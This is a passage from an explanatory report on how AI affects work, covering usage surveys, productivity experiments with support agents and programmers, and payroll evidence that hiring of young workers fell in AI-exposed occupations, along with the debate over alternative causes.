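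People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Respondents most often named judgement and knowledge of the particular situation as things AI would never manage. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year, while only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own.

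These are the views of regular Claude users. About 30% of them worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The conversation data are similarly skewed, since people use Claude disproportionately for programming. Anthropic cautions that the Index reflects use of Claude, not the labour market as a whole.

### What the user wants and what the AI does

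In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) analysed 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Instead of giving each conversation a single label, they used a model to compare it with O*NET's 332 general work activities and list both the activities the user was trying to accomplish and those the AI performed. The two lists had nothing in common in 40% of conversations.

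The developer's question about databases shows why this is useful. The user's goal is to learn, and the AI's action is to teach. Anthropic would label the conversation augmentation, which is accurate for the developer. But a senior colleague might otherwise have given the explanation, and the second list shows the AI doing part of that colleague's work.

Tomlinson and colleagues turned each list into a score for every occupation:

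Score = Σ (c × s × w)

The sum covers activities that make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. For each activity, c is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task, s is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w is the activity's importance in the occupation. If w is 0.3, c is 0.8 and s is 0.5, the activity adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 to the score.

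Occupations in media and finance tend to score higher for what the AI does, which suggests delegation. Food preparation and repair work tend to score higher for what users want to accomplish, since a chatbot can explain how to mend a boiler but can't mend it. Tomlinson and colleagues say it would be a mistake to equate one score with automation and the other with augmentation. They expect pay and employment to depend on business decisions and new kinds of work, which can't be seen in records of conversations.

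Some of the combined scores are also surprising. Lawyers, judges and related workers average 0.17, below waiters and other food servers at 0.20. This is probably because the activities are general ones shared by many occupations, so the score for waiters includes answering customers' questions, which chatbots do well.

Microsoft's checks suggest that such categories are blurred. Two people labelling the activities in 195 conversations did not agree very closely, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model agreed with people even less, at 0.40. The test covered activities rather than Anthropic's five patterns, but a model makes similar judgement calls when labelling either.

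### How much involvement workers want

A Stanford group that includes Brynjolfsson asked workers directly. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Yijia Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. For each task, workers chose a level on what the group calls the Human Agency Scale:

- H1: the AI does the task entirely on its own
- H2: the AI needs a little human input at a few points
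- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners
- H4: the AI needs substantial human input to finish
- H5: the task depends on a person's continuous involvement

Workers were positive about automating 46% of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. Equal partnership with AI was the most common preference in 45% of the occupations. The researchers also asked AI experts how much human involvement each task technically required. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on nearly half the tasks.

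The scale captures workers' preferences, which the Index misses. The developer in the example might happily choose H1 for the file conversion and H4 for the payment page, a mixture that an automation share compresses into one number. The scale also distinguishes a writer who delegates drafts by choice from one whose manager demands twenty a day, even if their transcripts look alike.

But the answers are preferences, which can change once people have used a tool for a few months. Workers also have an interest in staying involved, whether or not their involvement improves the result. Conflict seems most likely where workers want more involvement than the experts think necessary, since an employer who pays for the extra hours may prefer the experts' answer.

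## Experiments on skilled workers using AI

Experiments can show how much people would have done without AI, while records of AI use show only what they ask it to do. Researchers give some workers an AI tool, or allow it on some tasks, and compare the results with those of the other workers or tasks. Sometimes an employer gives workers a tool at different times over several months, which economists call a staggered rollout, and researchers compare the people who already have it with those still waiting.

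Most studies using pre-2025 models found that AI raised output and that novices gained the most. Later studies of programmers have complicated both findings.

### Customer support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents who worked for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most were in the Philippines and used chat to answer technical questions from small businesses in the United States. A session took about 40 minutes, most of it spent diagnosing the problem. An AI system built on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, suggested replies during each chat that the agent could send, edit or ignore.

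The company introduced the system mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Two trainers taught all the agents in small online sessions, so members of the same team got the tool in different months. Managers chose the order, and the agents who got the tool were already solving more problems than those who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the change in each agent's results after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it. The company had also run a pilot in which it gave the tool to a randomly chosen group of roughly half of about 50 workers. That group's gains were similar, although the researchers could not identify the control group and compared the chosen workers with all the other agents instead.

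With the tool, agents solved 15% more issues per hour, a rise of 0.30 from the earlier average of 1.97. Chats became shorter and agents handled more of them at once. Customers' ratings and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

The gains differed greatly by skill, meaning job performance rather than schooling. Less skilled agents, who had been slower, solved fewer problems or received worse ratings, resolved about 30% more issues per hour. The best and most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. An earlier draft of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14% and a gain of 34% for novices.

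The system's training probably explains much of this. The AI company gave extra weight to chats by top performers, so the system learned when they asked a question and how they calmed an angry customer. Novices' messages began to resemble those of the best agents, who had little to learn from a system trained on their own chats. The best agents still followed more of its suggestions over time, even though doing so made their conversations slightly worse.

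Gains were also largest on moderately rare problems, because agents already knew how to solve the common ones and the system had too few examples of the rarest ones to help.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that generative AI can disrupt how top-performing agents work.

### Writing, consulting and law

Three experiments from 2023, all summarised by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, tested people with more formal education. In Noy and Zhang's online experiment, participants given access to ChatGPT finished professional writing tasks more quickly. Choi and Schwarcz found that AI helped law students on a law school exam. Dell'Acqua and co-authors gave management consultants GPT-4, which improved the quality of their work on some tasks but made it worse on a task outside the model's abilities. In each experiment, most of the improvement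 came from the weaker performers.

The consulting experiment is the most useful for judging the other two because the researchers deliberately included a task that the model did badly. They called the boundary of the model's abilities a "jagged frontier" because two tasks may seem equally hard to a consultant even though the model can do only one of them.

The average gain in any trial depends on the tasks its designers choose. Suppose GPT-4 raises a consultant's score by 20 points on each of four tasks and lowers it by 20 points on a fifth. A trial with all five tasks finds an average gain of 12 points, and a trial with only the first four finds 20. In an ordinary week, a worker meets both kinds of task and isn't told which is which. Today's models can do many things that GPT-4 could not, so the particular task it failed in 2023 is now mainly of historical interest. But workers still have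 to recognise which tasks a model will fail, and people misjudged this in the experiments where they overruled the AI at the wrong moments.

The people in the law experiment had little experience, and an exam question comes with the relevant facts already selected. The result suggests that AI could help a first-year associate write a sounder analysis. It provides little evidence about a partner, whose value lies partly in knowing which facts to ask the client for.

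### Programmers, faster and then slower

Early trials with programmers also found large gains. Peng and co-authors recruited software engineers to write a small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as a programmer types, finished in about half the time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers with AI finished tasks 21 to 56% faster across the randomised trials of that period. Cui and co-authors ran three field experiments with developers doing their normal work and found an average gain of about 26%, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The tools in these trials mostly suggested the next few lines of code.

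The evaluation group METR then found the opposite among experts. Its trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for programming with AI, describes the trial. The developers worked on 246 tasks in projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When they could use AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

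Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster.

The developers in METR's study knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI tool to add. Their beliefs about how much the tool helped them differed from what METR measured, so surveys in which people estimate their own gains may be unreliable.

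### What METR found next

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they no longer trusted the method.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Margin of error |
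|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Tasks now took less time with AI, though chance could explain both results in the second trial. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers withheld work that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. For example, if AI would save a developer 5% of the time on seven tasks and 90% on three others, the average saving is about 30%, but if the developer withholds those three, the trial would measure 5%.

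METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier for AI enthusiasts to refuse. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was unclear how long each task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, but the data still covered only tasks that developers had been willing to submit.

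METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up by a material amount, so the 2025 slowdown should not be taken to describe current tools. The size of the gain is unclear. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI let them produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value and work 3 times as fast. The estimates for value and speed differ because people use AI for extra tasks that were never worth doing by hand, such as making an attractive dashboard for data that only they will look at. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

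By November 2026 METR was trying a design in which nobody has to work without AI. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot shows how much a better model adds to a person's work, but not how much AI adds altogether, because no group worked without AI.

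### A company that ordered twice the output

Trials measure single tasks, but employers care about a whole department's output. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. The officer and his colleagues followed 802 developers there and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, with no limit on spending.

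The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the order came. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing with use, though the heaviest users may already have been the most productive.

Nobody randomised who used AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's changes with those of colleagues in the same month. On their preferred estimate, AI users produced about 1.5 times as much by the end. The rest of the doubling occurred among both users and non-users, and could have come from better shared tools or something unrelated to AI. Two alternative methods, which compared new users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, either of which could be due to chance. He and colleagues think those methods understate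 a gain that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. New features and bug fixes grew at least as fast as routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half.

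| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

When code becomes easier to produce, economists would expect the people who judge it to become more valuable, since code and judgment are complements. This company instead let machines do much of the judging. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years. He and his colleagues regard the company as a near-ideal setting for AI, so other firms would probably see smaller gains.

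### More code, few more releases

A pull request is an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues traced the effect of AI through to *releases*, the finished versions of a program that developers publish. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal data to identify who used GitHub Copilot. They compared each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI without it showing up in the data.

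The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools. The first suggests code as a person types, the second edits files under supervision, and the third works unsupervised and returns a finished proposal. A commit is a saved set of changes.

| Weekly output | After adopting all three, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
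| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People may adopt a tool just as they get busy, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs anywhere, was followed by a 23% rise. Timing could therefore explain some of the 180% rise in commits measured for AI, but nowhere near all of it.

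They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the work from the stage before with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the incoming work by A while people put in the same effort as before. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the incoming work rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily that work can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ −3. If θ is one half, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, because someone still has to put the pieces together and check that they work.

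Demirer and colleagues' model also gives "augmentation" another meaning. AI augments developers when it makes their own effort more productive, as the first generation of tools does. It partially automates a stage when it produces work that a person must then review, as agents do. They point out that if AI cost nothing to use, the two would have the same effect on output. The amount of finished software depends less on whether AI augments or automates than on how many stages still need people.

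The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the extra apps had almost no users, perhaps because they are poorly made or because customers need longer to find them.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked AI adoption in 718 firms up to March 2026 and found a similar bottleneck. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished pieces of work did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back.

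### Do novices still gain most?

Studies of programmers do not all support the early finding about novices.

| Study | Less experienced, skilled or active | More experienced, skilled or active |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, support agents, 2020–21 | +30% issues solved per hour | Little change |
| Daniotti and colleagues, programmers, to 2024 | Hardly any gain | All of the measured gain |
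| Demirer and colleagues, supervised agents, 2025 | +217% commits, least active quarter | +62% commits, most active quarter |
| He and colleagues, one company, to 2026 | +27% pull requests, engineers below senior level | +42%, senior engineers |

In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the work of about 160,000 developers. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, but only the experienced programmers became more productive. The study was observational, not a trial, and its productivity figures stop at the end of 2024.

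The GitHub results strongly support the early finding only when gains are measured in percentages. The least active quarter of developers made about 0.4 commits (saved changes) a week before they had supervised agents, so a rise of 217% adds roughly one commit a week. The most active quarter averaged 20.7, so a rise of 62% adds about 13. Activity is also a poor measure of skill, since an excellent programmer may contribute to public projects only at weekends.

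At the company that ordered a doubling of output, the gains of junior, senior and more advanced engineers differed by amounts small enough to be due to chance. Managers gained most, at 86%, probably because AI let people who had been writing little code start writing it again. The age of the project mattered more than the engineer's seniority. Output rose by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR found, which also occurred in established projects.

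One plausible explanation for the difference between support agents and programmers is that they have to do different things with the AI's answer. A support agent can read a suggested reply in seconds and send it. A programmer has to decide whether several hundred lines will work with the rest of a system, which people learn to do from experience. On this account, novices gain most when they can use an answer as is, while experts gain at least as much as novices when the worker has to judge the answer. The studies were not designed to test this explanation. If it is right, novices should catch up as AI makes fewer mistakes.

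### Good for the novice, bad for the expert's pay

When AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, it augments the novices. The new support agents solve 30% more problems with AI. The experts are no worse at the job than before, but the price of their work may fall.

Suppose a novice solves 1.5 issues an hour, an expert solves 3, and the employer pays $5 per issue. With AI, the novice solves 1.95 an hour.

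| Hourly pay | Before AI | With AI, $5 per issue | With AI, $4 per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | $7.50 | $9.75 | $7.80 |
| Expert | $15.00 | $15.00 | $12.00 |

At the old price, the novice gains and the expert loses nothing. But novices can now solve many more problems, and if customers don't have more problems to solve, the employer can pay less for each one. At $4 per problem, the novice still earns slightly more than before, but the expert earns a fifth less for the same work. Gans described this conflict between newcomers and established experts, and here it arises from a measured change in output.

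AI assistance could reduce the best agents' bonuses. Managers at the company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied estimated that agents earned 20 to 40% of their pay by hitting targets, such as a number of chats per hour. If the company raises the targets as the average improves, the best agents could miss them even if they work as fast as before. The researchers had no data on individual pay, so they could not check whether this happened.

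The experts had also supplied the system's knowledge, which weakens their bargaining position for the reason Brynjolfsson gave in *The Turing Trap*. The company is also worse off later if the best agents increasingly send the system's replies instead of writing their own, because the next version will have fewer new solutions to learn from.

Experts are safer when customers want much more of the service, or when the hardest cases still need someone with long experience. When AI helps all workers equally, as at the company that doubled its pull requests, their ranking stays the same, and the question is how many of them the company needs.

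### What a fixed workforce hides

In most of these studies, the workers keep their jobs while researchers measure their output, so the number of workers cannot change in response to the results. For example, 100 support agents who each solve 1.97 issues an hour solve 197 in total. If each solves 2.27 with the tool, 87 agents can handle the same 197 issues. The measured productivity gain is 15% whether the company keeps all 100 agents and answers more customers or stops replacing people who leave until 87 remain.

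Giving the tool to more people would not let the experiment detect company-wide effects, because the researchers measure only the difference between agents with and without it. If the company responds to AI by freezing recruitment and cutting everyone's hourly rate by 5%, these changes affect both groups equally and do not show up in the estimate.

The experiments may also leave out the people most affected. Call centres lose about 60% of their agents each year by industry estimates, so they hire constantly. The AI tool made new agents less likely to leave. That is good for those agents, but it means fewer vacancies for people who have never worked there, and the data doesn't include them.

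Studies that compare whole firms can better measure effects on employment. Chen and Stratton found no change in total employment that they could attribute to coding agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers alone was much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% remained possible. Their method would still miss changes that affect all firms at once, for example if AI made every software company more cautious about hiring, including those that had not yet bought the tools.

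## Payroll evidence on young and experienced workers

Payroll records can show how many people a firm goes on to hire, which experiments on a fixed group of workers cannot. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow employment by age and occupation up to June 2026. The title compares workers aged 22 to 25, who may feel the effects of AI first, to the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. The August 2026 revision presents six facts, about total employment, young workers, the trend over time, hiring, the type of AI use, and pay. The study is the most direct test so far of whether automation and augmentation affect jobs differently, because it compares changes in employment with data from Anthropic that labels conversations as one or the other.

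### Who is in the records

ADP runs the payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and counted only full-time workers under 70. That left between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. A smaller sample of firms goes back to January 2018, giving a longer record from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. ADP helps to fund the Stanford lab where he and his co-authors work, and the records are private, so outsiders can check only the results that the lab publishes for each occupation.

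ADP matches more than 7,000 standard job titles to official occupations, but about 30% of workers have no title on record. The researchers filled most of these gaps from the same person's earlier or later records. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12% with the gaps filled and by 8% without.

They measured exposure to AI in two ways. One was β, the score based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. They used it to sort occupations into five groups.

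| Exposure group | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Cleaners, warehouse labourers, plumbers |
| 2 | Electricians, nursing assistants, waiters |
| 3 | Registered nurses, schoolteachers, truck drivers |
| 4 | Lawyers, financial analysts, graphic designers |
| 5 (most exposed) | Software developers, accountants, customer service representatives |

Exposed jobs are therefore not always skilled. Nurses need more training than receptionists, but receptionists are in group 5. The other measure came from Anthropic's usage data, which show each occupation's overall level of use, automation share and augmentation share.

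### A shortfall of 19%

The payroll records show no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in exposed jobs (groups 4 and 5) and rose by about 10% in other jobs (groups 1 to 3). The study's headline figure of 19% is how far employment in exposed jobs fell below the level it would have reached if it had also risen by 10% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

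The shortfall correctly measures the jobs lost to AI only if AI had no effect on the less exposed jobs. But a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a warehouse, which lowers employment in the exposed jobs and raises it in the less exposed ones. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample were in the exposed jobs and 43 in the others. By June 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47. If the exposed jobs had grown by 10%, roughly as the others did, they would have had 63 workers, so 12 are missing. But if all four extra workers in the less exposed jobs came from the exposed ones, the less exposed jobs would not have grown without AI. If the exposed jobs had also stayed level, at 57, only about 6 workers would be missing.

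Older workers had no comparable gap. The next table shows how employment in the most exposed group changed relative to the least exposed group at firms with records since 2018.

| Age | Most exposed group compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 |

Only the first figure is statistically significant. The gap for young workers also extends beyond technology. It barely changes when excluding computer occupations, and narrows only from 19.3 to 16.6 points when excluding technology firms, in the larger sample that starts in 2021. Five other measures of exposure give similar results, with young workers' employment in the most exposed group falling by 10 to 13%.

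There is some evidence that the fall was larger where people use AI more. Employment of young people in the most exposed group fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use of Claude per worker, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. But states with high use probably differ from the others in many other ways, including which companies are based there.

### Fewer hires, and little change in pay

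The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave their employers, and their departure rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. This fits the interviews in which companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but reduced hiring.

A hiring slowdown quickly reduces the number of workers aged 22 to 25, because everyone leaves that group within four years by turning 26. A firm that stopped recruiting people under 26 would have no workers in the group after four years, even if it never dismissed anyone.

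For the same reason, a general slowdown in hiring could produce some of the gap even if AI had no effect. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on firms hiring at that time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. Hiring ages differ less between exposed and other jobs in those groups, so a general slowdown probably explains only part of the gap.

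Base pay followed similar trends in exposed and less exposed jobs. Averages can mislead, because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with more senior, better-paid staff. The researchers therefore also looked separately at people who stayed with one firm and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at every age. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure.

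Base pay leaves out bonuses, commission, overtime and shares. The customer support agents in Brynjolfsson's earlier study earned much of their pay through bonuses, and a cut in bonuses would not appear in these figures. Employers also seldom cut salaries quickly. In Autor and Thompson's theory, losing easy tasks raises pay and losing expert tasks lowers it, so the two effects may also have cancelled out.

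### Automation and augmentation in one regression

Occupations with a high automation share also tend to be ones whose tasks people often bring to Claude. An occupation in the lowest automation group accounts on average for 0.05% of conversations, and one in the highest for 0.73%. A simple comparison could therefore confuse automation with heavy use. To separate them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put all three measures into one regression, which they ran for each age group:

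Change in employment = a + b₁ × automation + b₂ × augmentation + b₃ × overall use + error

Each measure is in standard deviations, so b₁ is the difference in employment growth between two occupations one standard deviation apart in automation but equal in augmentation and overall use. The table gives b₁ and b₂ in percent, first with Anthropic's March 2025 data and then with three later releases combined. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

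| Age | Automation, March 2025 | Augmentation, March 2025 | Automation, later data | Augmentation, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −8.4* | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | −4.1* | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −1.8* | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +1.4* |

For the youngest workers, each standard deviation increase in automation share was associated with a loss of about 10% of jobs, and the loss shrank with age. This supports the distinction, because Anthropic's labels describe only how people talk to Claude and might not have predicted employment at all.

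The result for augmentation is weaker. If machines that extend people's abilities raise demand for their work, employment should have grown faster where the augmentation share was higher. It did so only for workers over 40, by about 2% over three and a half years. For everyone under 41, the estimates are too small to distinguish from zero and turn slightly negative in the later data, so augmentation seems to have had little effect on young workers' employment.

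Even the small gain for older workers is uncertain. In the March 2025 data, each standard deviation increase in overall use of Claude was associated with 3.7% fewer jobs for workers over 50, a loss larger than the gain from augmentation. The match between job titles and occupations also looks rough for senior jobs, since chief executives are the largest occupation in ADP's most exposed group, ahead of customer service representatives. Chief executives have one of the highest augmentation shares, so errors in classifying them could affect this result more than most.

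The labels also change between releases. Supervisors of office staff are among the most automated occupations in the March 2025 data but among the most augmented in the later releases, which also include API traffic. The first labels came from conversations at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, two years into the period. A firm that had stopped hiring juniors for other reasons might well have given their work to Claude afterwards, which would produce the same correlation.

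In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the declines came where AI "automates rather than augments labor". They now write "complementary usage" instead of "augmentation", because "labour-augmenting" has a different meaning in growth theory. The new term is confusing in another way, because the label records only that the user and Claude worked together. The regression tested whether such use raises demand for labour and found no sign that it does for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that these measures capture little about new products and new kinds of work, which they regard as the strongest way for technology to complement people.

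### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI could affect a new accountant more than one with twenty years' experience because of the kinds of knowledge each relies on. *Codified* knowledge can be written down and taught, such as tax rules or the syntax of a programming language. *Tacit* knowledge comes from practice, such as sensing that a client is leaving something out. A language model learns from text, so it should be better at replacing codified knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have. Senior staff have both kinds.

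To test this, the researchers scored occupations on each kind of knowledge. Their main text says the scores are based on required education, experience and training, but their appendix describes a different method, in which a language model rated 7,514 job titles from their descriptions. It gave each title one score from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and another for tacit knowledge. The instructions listed mathematics, law and programming as examples of codified knowledge, and negotiation, coaching and mechanical repair as examples of tacit knowledge.

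Employment of the youngest workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. When the researchers controlled for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the result for senior workers remained, but the one for young workers was no longer statistically significant. Codified knowledge is mostly what people learn at college, so it is hard to tell from the data whether demand fell for that knowledge or for young graduates.

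The explanation also does not fit well with Brynjolfsson's own study of customer support. In that study, the AI passed on the best agents' tacit knowledge to novices, who gained the most. If novices now do nearly as well as experts for less pay, employers should want more of them.

At least two explanations could reconcile the findings. If AI helps each novice solve more problems but customers have no more problems than before, firms may need fewer novices. Or experienced workers may give AI the tasks they used to give to juniors, so firms don't hire the novices the tool would have helped. The second explanation fits the payroll data better, since employment weakened only among young workers, but the records don't show who does which task.

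### What else could explain the gap?

Critics have proposed several causes other than AI. One way to test them is to compare occupations that are similar in some other respect and see how much of the gap remains. These results compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group with those in the least exposed.

| What the comparison takes into account | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
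| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work, from job adverts | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. In *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that AI came too late to have caused the early fall in hiring. They point out that OpenAI did not launch its version of ChatGPT for companies until August 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI in the next six months.

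Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates are in fields such as construction, where exposure to AI is low, and that the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. But they measured sensitivity with data from before 2020, and they accept that this measure may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

The researchers have largely conceded the point about the early period. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study's main results every month, describes their February 2026 revision. With the fullest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and other factors probably caused the earlier ones. The headline shortfall of 19% is still measured from November 2022, so it presumably includes some of that earlier decline.

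In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, which may make firms less keen to recruit beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on the ADP data and got the opposite result. AI exposure still predicted a lower share of young recruits, while remote work no longer did.

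By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by 1.5 points for each standard deviation of AI exposure, relative to 2019. But the same estimate was −0.6 in both 2018 and 2022, so 2019 was an unusually high starting point. About 0.9 points of the fall came after 2022. The two teams also define juniors differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the job. Until someone explains why the two datasets give different results, remote work remains a serious alternative explanation.

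**Trends before ChatGPT.** Frank and co-authors reported in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that the decline had started before ChatGPT's release. The ADP data also show that young people in exposed jobs were already losing ground. They had done unusually well early in the pandemic, when many of them could work from home. Relative to the least exposed jobs, their employment rose about 13 points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points.

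Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and that the other 17 took the gap well below its earlier level. This is good evidence that the decline was more than a return to normal, but it does not rule out a slower change that began before the pandemic or was caused by it, for example through disrupted schooling.

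The most damaging objection concerns education. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees roughly halves the gap, from −17.9 to −9.1 points, and the remainder could plausibly be due to chance. In the larger sample starting in 2021, the gap shrinks from −19.3 to −5.9 points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest treating the two figures as the ends of a range. If degrees mainly indicate the kind of knowledge that AI can replace, then adjusting for them removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better. If demand for young graduates fell for another reason, the smaller one is better. The payroll data do not show which is right.

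In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made much less difference. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, exposure made a clear difference, and the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers up to age 30. So the evidence linking job losses to AI exposure is clearer for young customer service workers than for young graduates in general. The regression that separates automation from augmentation includes no measure of education, so it is open to the same objection.

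### A weaker gap in the national survey

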